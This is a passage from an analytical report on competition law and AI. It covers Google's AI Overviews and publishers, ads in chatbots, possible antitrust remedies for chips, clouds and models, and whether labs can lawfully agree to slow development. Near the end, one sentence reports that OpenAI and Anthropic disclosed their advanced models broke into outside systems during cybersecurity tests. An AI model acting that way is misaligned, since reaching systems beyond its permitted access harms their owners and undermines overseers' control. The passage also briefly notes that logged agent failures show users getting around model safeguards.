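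If summaries caused the whole gap, 100 searches would lead to about 13.9 clicks instead of 15. Judge Mehta found that AI Overviews had raised Google's US queries by up to 2%. A 2% increase would bring the total to 14.2 clicks, a loss of about 5%. Sites that mainly answer simple questions would lose much more, and Google has since shown summaries on more searches. But Google objected to Pew's method, which does have a problem. Summaries appear more often for questions that can be answered in a sentence, and some of those searches would not have led to a click even without a summary.

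Google argues more broadly that AI answers lead people to search more and ask longer questions, which gives more sites a chance to appear. In August 2025 it said that total clicks from Search to websites had been fairly stable over the previous year and their quality had risen slightly. It did not publish the data, and the total could have stayed stable despite large losses for news sites if forums and video sites gained.

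### The cases over AI answers

On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI answers without proper payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up search traffic. It is also looking at YouTube, where creators have to let Google use their videos for AI while Google bars rival developers from training on them. Google replied that the case risked "stifling innovation" in a market that is more competitive than ever.

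One of the two theories of harm is exploitation, which Article 102 covers, because Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers that cannot leave. The facts fit this theory fairly well, since Google handles around 90% of searches in much of Europe and publishers get no separate payment for appearing in an AI Overview. The hardest question is what a fair payment would be, because search engines have long shown short extracts, which publishers accepted in return for visitors.

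The other theory is exclusion of rivals. Google can use a publisher's article in an AI answer because the publisher needs to stay in Search, while OpenAI or Anthropic may have to license the same article. That gives Google a cheaper input than its rivals have. The size of this advantage is unknown, and the best assistants compete without it. YouTube may be the stronger example, because its videos have fewer substitutes than news articles do.

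American publishers need a theory of exclusion because the Sherman Act does not forbid a monopolist from offering its suppliers a bad deal. The education company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, followed in September. They argue that Google gives publishers search traffic only if they supply content for its AI answers. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing. It resembles tying, except that the stronger company requires the other to supply something rather than buy it. Google called the claims meritless.

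Google's AI Overviews resemble the AdX and DFP case in one respect: publishers accept something they don't want in order to keep something they need. But AdX and DFP were separate products, while Google can argue that an AI Overview is simply a better results page. Publishers would also have to show harm to competition in some market, beyond their own loss of readers.

The UK has a more direct tool in strategic market status, which the CMA gave Google in search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct rule that would let publishers keep their content out of AI answers and AI training while remaining in ordinary search results. Google said it was exploring such a control for AI features in Search, but that the control must not make Search fragmented or confusing.

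A clean opt-out would remove the threat that makes it so costly for publishers to refuse, but it might not bring readers back. If one newspaper withdraws its article about a new tax rule, Google can write the same answer from ten others, and the newspaper loses its link in the summary. A publisher with exclusive reporting or specialist data has more bargaining power. The rest would gain much more by refusing together, but that may break competition law unless governments allow it.

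### Who sells the ads in an assistant?

Another reason for Google to keep readers on its own pages is that it gets a larger share of the ad money there. When the shoe shop from the first section buys space on a newspaper's site through Google's tools, Google keeps about $3.20 of every $10, but it keeps all $10 when the shop buys an ad beside an AI Overview. Google depends on publishers to keep writing the pages its answers draw on, but each extra reader it keeps today is worth more to it than one it sends away.

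Assistants are also starting to carry ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States, on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. It places labelled ads below answers and says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and Google said early that year that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or the UK.

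OpenAI reportedly asked early advertisers for about $60 per thousand impressions, six times the price in the shoe shop example. At that price, a shop that will pay $2 for a click would need one reader in 33 to click, instead of one in 200. Advertisers may find that worthwhile if people who ask ChatGPT about running shoes are about to buy some, but they have to rely largely on OpenAI's own figures to find out whether that's true.

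OpenAI owns the ad space in ChatGPT and decides which ads fill it, as Google does in Search. This resembles the ad tech stack, but the conflict of interest is weaker because each company sells its own space, so no outside publisher loses money if the company changes the auction. Advertisers could still overpay if ChatGPT became so important that they had to advertise there. For now they have many alternatives, including Google, whose search ads earn more in a day than OpenAI said in March its ads would earn in a year.

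Google is in a different position, because Judge Mehta found that it has a monopoly in search text ads. When it introduced ads in AI Overviews, it placed them through existing campaigns and did not let advertisers buy or refuse that space separately. A company selling ads in a rival assistant has to persuade each advertiser to try something new, while Google can move budgets it already manages. Google could plausibly be using its search monopoly as leverage in AI advertising, though advertisers may welcome the convenience, and there is little public evidence that rivals have lost sales as a result.

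The closest match to ad tech would be a company that sells ads for other people's chatbots while running its own. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that Google had tested ads in the chatbots of two start-ups, iAsk and Liner, through its AdSense service. If many small chatbots came to depend on Google for advertisers, Google could favour its own assistant or take a large share of their income, much as AdX did with newspapers. The tests were small, and chatbot makers can use other ad companies. But Judge Brinkema's decree excludes AdSense, so its rules would not apply if chatbot makers did come to depend on Google.

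## Comparing the cases: which remedies could work in AI

Authorities in the United States and Europe have found that Google broke competition law in advertising or search. None has yet made such a finding about AI chips, cloud computing or frontier models. The last column shows the time from the formal start of each case to the outcome beside it.

| Case | Bottleneck | Theory of harm | Main evidence | Outcome | Years taken |
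|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ad tech, US | Bids from AdWords advertisers | Tying AdX to DFP, and auction rules that favoured AdX | Internal emails, a 91% share of ad serving, a fee twice that of rivals | Conduct rules for six years | 3.6 |
| Google ad tech, EU | Ad server and buying tools | Self-preferencing | Auction rules, lower bids on rival exchanges | €2.95 billion fine, no decision on a cure | 4.2 |
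| Google Search, US | Default placement on phones and browsers | Exclusive contracts that denied rivals users and data | Contracts covering about half of US queries | Limits on exclusivity, data sharing | 4.9 |
| Meta's social apps, US | Networks of friends | Buying potential rivals | Shares in a market without TikTok | Meta won | 4.9 |
| Cloud, UK | AWS and Azure | Switching costs, dearer Microsoft software on rival clouds | Prices, contracts, fewer than 1% of customers switching a year | Promises from AWS and Microsoft | 2.5 |
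| WhatsApp, EU | Access to WhatsApp's users | Shutting out rival assistants | Users lost when a chatbot moved to its own app | Interim order | 0.5 |
| Nvidia, France | Chips and CUDA | Dependence on one supplier | Not public | No ruling yet | 3.2 so far |

In the cases where an authority acted, some customers could not easily leave. The FTC lost against Meta largely because Americans could spend their time on TikTok instead. But others were often harmed more than the customers who couldn't leave. Small advertisers stayed on AdWords, while publishers and rival exchanges were harmed. In the UK, companies that depend on Windows Server stay with Microsoft, and Amazon and Google lose cloud sales. An investigator looking at AI should therefore find out who can't switch, such as a hospital with all its records in one cloud, before looking at which lab sells the most.

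Physical scarcity is the biggest difference between the two industries. AdX can answer one more publisher's request at almost no cost, so a rule that makes Google serve everyone equally takes nothing from its existing customers. A similar rule for AI chips could leave existing customers with less computing capacity, because a chip that one lab is using is not available to another.

Frontier AI also has more rivals than ad tech. Judge Brinkema is relying on her rules to attract a serious competitor to an ad server with 91% of its market. In AI, three labs receive most business spending on models, and open-weight developers are only months behind. An AI remedy mostly has to stop suppliers from shutting out existing companies, which is easier than creating a new competitor.

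### Separating ownership

The options in AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* include keeping cloud companies out of the model market, making Big Tech companies sell their clouds, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

If a court applied the forced sale to Google, Google Cloud would become a separate company that rents out computing and sells Google's TPU chips, while Google kept Gemini. The new company would earn as much from a Claude customer as from a Gemini customer, so it would have no reason to slow Claude down. The judge would not need to find a buyer, which was one of the obstacles to selling AdX, because Google could give the shares to its own shareholders, as AT&T did when it gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Compliance would be easy to check, since the owners of a listed company are mostly publicly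 known.

Divestiture would pose larger practical problems than in ad tech. Search, YouTube and Gemini share data centres and chips with Google's cloud customers. Google would become the biggest customer of the divested company, under a supply contract that the court would have to supervise for years. Nvidia's strongest competitor in chips would also lose its guaranteed buyer. Prince, Sokol and Zhu (2025), in a paper for a technology industry group, call the forced sale of core products a rare and experimental remedy that can harm consumers. All three disclose recent work for Google, but both judges in the Google cases shared much of their caution.

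Selling only the stakes in labs would be simpler, and it has a precedent. In 1961 the Supreme Court ordered the chemical company DuPont to sell its 23% of General Motors, because the shares gave DuPont an advantage in selling paint and fabric to the carmaker. Nvidia's investments in labs that buy its chips raise a similar concern, and an order to sell them would leave the chip business intact.

Ordering Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic could backfire. The stake gives Amazon a reason not to hold Claude back, and after a sale Amazon would still own both a cloud and a model that competes with Claude.

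### Interoperability and portability

Nvidia's licence for CUDA forbids users to reverse-engineer compiled programs in order to run them on another company's chips. An interoperability order could remove that clause and make Nvidia publish the specifications of each new feature before release. A monitor could run the same few hundred programs on Nvidia and AMD chips after every update and see which fail.

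The order might achieve little. A program tuned for Nvidia's chips can run correctly on AMD's but slowly, and no court can sensibly order Nvidia to tune programs for AMD's chips. Early publication would also show AMD what Nvidia is planning. The large labs already pay engineers to adapt their models to several kinds of chip, so the benefit would go mainly to smaller buyers, who account for about 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

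For a consumer assistant, the nearest equivalent is a right for users to move their history to another assistant. OpenAI would have to let ChatGPT users send their saved memories and conversations to Claude or Gemini in a documented format, and keep the copy up to date for as long as they wanted. A monitor could check this with little effort by opening test accounts, transferring their data and looking for anything missing. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* included interoperability among the standards that regulators might set for the most capable models.

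Apple has prominently opposed interoperability rules. In June 2024 it withheld its new AI features from EU customers, arguing that the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Apple had a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, but the risk is more serious for an assistant's memory, which may include medical and family matters. A user could give all of it to a fraudulent app with one careless click. Users should probably have to confirm each transfer, even though some would give up before finishing.

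### Equal access to models and chips

Labs also supply companies they compete with. Each major model provider has a policy that lets it cut off rival app developers, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

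*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A monitor could check speed quite easily. Suppose Claude takes 10 seconds on average to answer a coding request, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and the maker of a rival coding tool suspects that its requests take half a second longer than those from Anthropic's own tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting that delay, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the monitor would need roughly 250 timed requests through each tool (16 × (2 ÷ 0.5)²). The main difficulty would be keeping the lab from recognising the test accounts.

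Quality is harder to check. A lab could quietly send a rival's requests to a smaller model, or keep its best model for its own products. It could also offer volume discounts that only its favored customers are large enough to earn. Most lawsuits would probably be about what "unjust" means. *AI Neutrality* (2026) draws on older self-preferencing cases, including the EU's 2022 case over the visibility Amazon gave its own retail offers. In the United States, a lab could cite *Trinko* to argue that it has no duty to help competitors. Brookings expects neither Congress nor current antitrust law to provide a remedy.

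Equal access to scarce hardware is hard even to define. Suppose Amazon has 100,000 new chips, its model team wants 60,000 and outside labs want 90,000. A proportional rule gives everyone two-thirds of their request, so Amazon's team gets 40,000 and the outside labs get 60,000. If the outside labs expect rationing and double their orders to 180,000, they get 75,000 and Amazon's team gets 25,000. Amazon would then inflate its own order. Charging everyone the same high price doesn't solve the problem, because whatever Amazon's team pays stays inside Amazon, just as a WhatsApp fee costs Meta's own assistant nothing.

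A narrower rule could work. It would require the chip supplier to honour the delivery dates in signed contracts, record every change to the queue and the reason for it, and never delay an order because the customer had also bought from a competitor. That would address the complaint Jonathan Ross made about Nvidia when he ran Groq, and a judge would not have to divide up the supply. Nvidia says it already allocates chips fairly. If that's true, the rule should require few changes from it.

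The Federal Trade Commission may face an easier version of the access question with Arm, whose processor designs many chip companies license. Bologa (2026) writes in *AI Antitrust* that the agency is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of those designs while competing in data-centre chips. Arm can license a design to one more customer without taking it from another, just as Google can with bids from AdX.

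### Sharing data

Agent logs would be the strongest candidate for a data-sharing order in AI, because rivals can't find them on the web. A court could make the leading agent provider share records of failed tasks with qualified competitors, much as Google must share some search records. A committee would choose a sample, strip out names and check that the provider had not removed the useful cases.

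The logs contain customers' code, contracts and passwords, and much of that belongs to businesses whose agreements forbid its use in training. Removing everything confidential could leave little to learn from. Some logged failures also show how a user got around a model's safeguards, and the provider should fix those weaknesses before anyone circulates the records. Sharing can also weaken competition for early customers, as Hagiu and Wright warn, since a newcomer could wait for the leader's records instead of paying to gather its own.

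Without evidence of how quickly the benefit of extra logs shrinks, an order would be a guess. Courts have better grounds to stop companies from blocking rivals' access to data that is already for sale. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned about acquisitions aimed at hoarding data or cutting off rivals, according to Dallas Express. A ban on exclusive licences for large archives would address part of that concern, and a regulator could enforce it by reading the contracts.

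### Limits on exclusivity

The one-year limit on Google's default contracts already applies to Gemini, but a similar limit would work badly for contracts to supply computing power. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips stay useful for five years. If its only tenant can leave after a year, the company may have recovered about $2 billion by then and would have to find someone else to cover the rest. A lender would refuse to finance the project or charge a high interest rate.

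Courts can leave long commitments in place and ban only the exclusive terms. A lab could promise Microsoft $30 billion over several years and still buy from Amazon, sell its models through any cloud and use any chips. The rule would forbid Nvidia from offering a lease guarantee or an investment on condition that the customer fill a site with Nvidia's hardware. The obvious way around the rule is a discount that grows with the supplier's share of a customer's purchases, so the rule would have to cover those discounts too.

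Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, makes the main academic case for leaving the partnerships alone. He argues that they most likely divide the work efficiently, with platforms supplying money and computing power while developers supply expertise. He also finds that developers typically work with several platforms without exclusivity. This is a good argument against banning the partnerships, but a weak one against banning exclusive terms. If few companies use such terms, banning them would do little harm and would mainly protect small labs that can't negotiate as OpenAI did.

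### Merger control

Regulators can still set conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face before the companies combine, which they did not do when Google bought DoubleClick. They could make Nvidia's promise of openness legally binding by requiring Hugging Face's tools to support AMD, Google and Amazon chips at least as well as they do on the day of the purchase. A monitor could then measure how long it takes to get new models running properly on each maker's chips.

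That baseline would become outdated, because nobody can compare support for a 2029 chip with support in 2027. Conditions can also clash with other governments' rules, as Nvidia found when US export controls put it in breach of promises it had made to China. Blocking the purchase would avoid both problems, but Hugging Face's owners would lose a $12.9 billion sale, and investors may back fewer start-ups if they can't sell them to large companies.

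The European Commission may struggle to review the deal at all. It normally needs at least two of the companies involved to have EU turnover above €250 million, and Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at only $150 million. The Commission did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which was also below the threshold. Nvidia challenged that review, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. A win for Nvidia would make it easier to buy small AI companies without scrutiny, even when their software matters far more than their revenue suggests.

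Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal. They argue that Europe could stop relying on a few companies' models but come to rely on one company's chips. The concern is reasonable, although Nvidia could steer developers towards its hardware through free software without owning Hugging Face.

Google's purchase of DoubleClick also shows why a regulator might approve a harmful deal in good faith, since Google had no monopoly in those markets at the time. The stronger reason to act now is that Nvidia already supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the regulator doesn't have to predict that Nvidia will become powerful.

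### Technical monitors

Judge Mehta's technical committee will vet competitors and audit the supply of search results, according to Digiday. A monitor for AI companies would need people who understand chip scheduling and model evaluation, and most of them work for those companies or their rivals. The Search committee usefully includes members from outside the search industry, and an AI monitor could also recruit from outside its industry.

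The access a monitor needs depends on the order. For a cloud, it would need the log of who asked for chips, when, and who got them. For an API, it could buy the service like any customer and would rarely need to inspect the company's internal systems. Monitoring an API this way is cheaper, and it is safer because a monitor with access to source code or unreleased models becomes a target for spies. When inspection is unavoidable, the monitor should work on the company's own computers and take no copies away.

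In the ad tech case, the US Department of Justice cited a 1961 Supreme Court warning that no injunction is likely to list every way a company may harm competition. Google repeatedly replaced one auction rule with another, which supports that warning, although even the government's economist thought well-enforced rules might be enough. An AI order should probably combine a few specific duties with a general ban on evasion, so that the monitor can report a new tactic without waiting for the judge to amend the list of duties.

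### How long a case takes

Google completed its purchase of DoubleClick in March 2008. The federal government sued almost fifteen years later, in January 2023. The court ruled on liability in April 2025 and on remedies in September 2026, about eighteen and a half years after the purchase. Earlier attention from the agencies would therefore have saved much more time than faster courts, which could have shortened only the last fifth of that period.

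OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after the ad tech complaint and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later, with many smaller releases in between. The 43 months from complaint to remedy ruling therefore covered about one and a half such generations. Abilities changed much more than that suggests. As Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the research group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would increase about 1,700-fold over 43 months. Even at METR's older estimate of seven months, it would increase about 70-fold.

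If the government sued in December 2026 over a company's lead in AI models and the case took as long as the ad tech case, a remedy ruling would come in July 2030. The company could easily have lost its lead by then. The judge would also hear arguments, as Judges Mehta and Brinkema did, that new technology was about to solve the problem.

Other parts of the AI supply chain change much more slowly. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, the year before Google completed the DoubleClick purchase, and programmers still depend on it. Amazon's cloud dates from 2006. Data centre contracts run for many years, and phone makers' default settings have stayed valuable through several generations of search technology. A long case still makes sense in these markets because the bottleneck will probably still exist when the remedy arrives. Against a lab, agencies would do better to act on specific contracts and acquisitions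 and, where the harm could become permanent, to use interim orders like the one on WhatsApp.

### Rules in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids much of the delay by making the largest platforms follow fixed rules without first requiring proof that they harmed competition. Among other things, these platforms must let users move their data and let outside services work with their operating systems, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses, a process due to take six months.

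Legislators wrote the Digital Markets Act's list of covered services before ChatGPT existed. The list includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no category for AI models. WhatsApp is already a gatekeeper service, yet the Commission used ordinary abuse-of-dominance law against WhatsApp's chatbot ban, presumably because no rule in the Act clearly covered it.

The UK system is more flexible, because the CMA writes separate rules for each company with strategic market status. Deciding on that status can take up to nine months. The CMA began investigating Google's position in search in January 2025 and proposed its rule on publishers and AI answers a year later. A company can also defend itself by showing that its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm, which the EU Act does not allow. The drawback is that the CMA may also choose not to act. In cloud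 computing, it chose promises from AWS and Microsoft over designating them.

Opponents of advance rules say such rules discourage investment. According to Dallas Express, Slater contrasted the "sledgehammer of regulation" with the "scalpel of antitrust" and warned that premature rules can protect incumbents, who can afford to comply. She has not argued for leaving AI alone, and Bologa quotes her more recent concern that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through prices, bundling or better access to computing.

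A rule's effect on investment depends on which profits it removes. Suppose a lab can spend $10 billion on a model with a one-in-five chance of earning $60 billion. Its expected return is $12 billion, so it goes ahead. A rule that cut the possible earnings to $45 billion would lower the expected return to $9 billion and end the project. A rule that removed only the $3 billion the lab would have earned by shutting out rivals would leave an expected return of $11.4 billion, and the lab would still build the model. Price controls and forced sharing of weights are closer to the first kind of rule, while bans on retaliation and exclusive contracts are closer to the second.

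Waiting can also do harm, because rivals may invest less if they expect the leader to change the rules, as the government argued in ad tech. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa cites, expect market power in AI to lower the wages of displaced workers while keeping AI prices high. In *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) concluded from the Google Search ruling that AI needs a forward-looking competition policy.

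Rules set in advance work best where the bottleneck is long-standing and the duty is simple, such as letting customers move data between clouds or keeping phones open to several assistants. Regulators know too little about which practices will matter for frontier models, so a power to investigate quickly would be more useful there than a list of duties.

### When access could be dangerous

Labs offer some abilities, mainly in hacking and biology, only to vetted customers. An equal-access order without a safety exception could force them to sell those abilities to any competitor that asked. But a broad exception would be easy to abuse. Judge Brinkema rejected Google's security defence in the ad-tech case partly because the company's own staff contradicted it.

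A court could likewise check a lab's stated reasons against its conduct. The lab could refuse a customer on safety grounds if it also refused others who posed a similar risk, recorded its reason at the time and applied the same standard to its own products. An outside safety institute could review disputed refusals, so the judge would not have to decide whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

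A lab can cut off an API customer who misuses a model, but it can't recall weights that someone has copied, and a buyer with the weights can train the safeguards away. An order to release weights is therefore almost irreversible, which is unusual for an antitrust remedy, and judges are reluctant to order even a sale that they might later regret.

The need for such an order has also fallen. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download. Rivals can therefore build on a strong model without a court's help. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their advanced models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so owners of the latest closed models have a real reason for caution.

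Competition could also make every lab hurry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly think progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can stop alone without losing ground to rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could limit the pace. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* indicates that the EU's competition chief sees rivalry more favourably. Competition lets customers leave a careless lab and lets labs find faults in one another's work, but customers won't leave a lab over risks that fall on everyone else.

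Remedies differ in how much they would intensify a race among AI labs. An order that gave a fifth lab enough chips to train a frontier model would add another competitor at the frontier. Letting a hospital switch cloud providers, or a user take a chat history to another assistant, would intensify the race very little. A court worried about safety could still order most of the milder remedies.

### Can labs agree to slow down?

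An agreement among rivals to delay better products is close to the conduct that antitrust law condemns most readily. US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they treat some, including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves. Felstead explains that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, and would then not consider any safety justification.

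He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which several labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, until the problem is fixed. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself, because there is no agreement, but high if the labs sign a pact. Separate contracts between each lab and a common auditor are easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. A plaintiff would also use the commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible to prove an agreement.

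A safety defence might fail even if the court agreed to weigh it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence by engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would make buildings dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might be more generous when there are catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a lab that relied on this argument would still face years of litigation and possibly triple damages.

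That litigation began on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

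The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to a slowdown, not just that they talked about one, and show what it cost them. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes possible harm to paid subscribers. If a delayed model would have been worth $3 a month more to each of 10 million subscribers for three months, the loss would be $90 million, or $270 million after trebling. The companies could reply that nobody knows when the model would have appeared or whether it would have been safe to sell.

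The labs have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable even if the labs are sincere, because a pause among today's leading labs would protect those labs' market shares as well as the public.

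Most of the antitrust experts in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. The Justice Department could respond to specific plans with business review letters, in which it states whether it would challenge them. The agencies are also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already give labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

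Antitrust law probably leaves room for labs to share test methods, reports of security flaws and warnings about dangerous behaviour, since none of these requires a lab to delay a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that even cooperation on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny, so a clear letter from federal enforcers would be useful. A letter would not be enough for a joint pause, because it cannot bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

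Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to pause when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying it, and the government rather than the market leaders would decide when a pause starts and ends. He thinks such a law is unlikely soon. It would also bind only labs under its jurisdiction, while Anthropic wants any pause to include well-resourced developers in several countries. An American antitrust exemption would have the same limit, because it would not protect labs from the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition.
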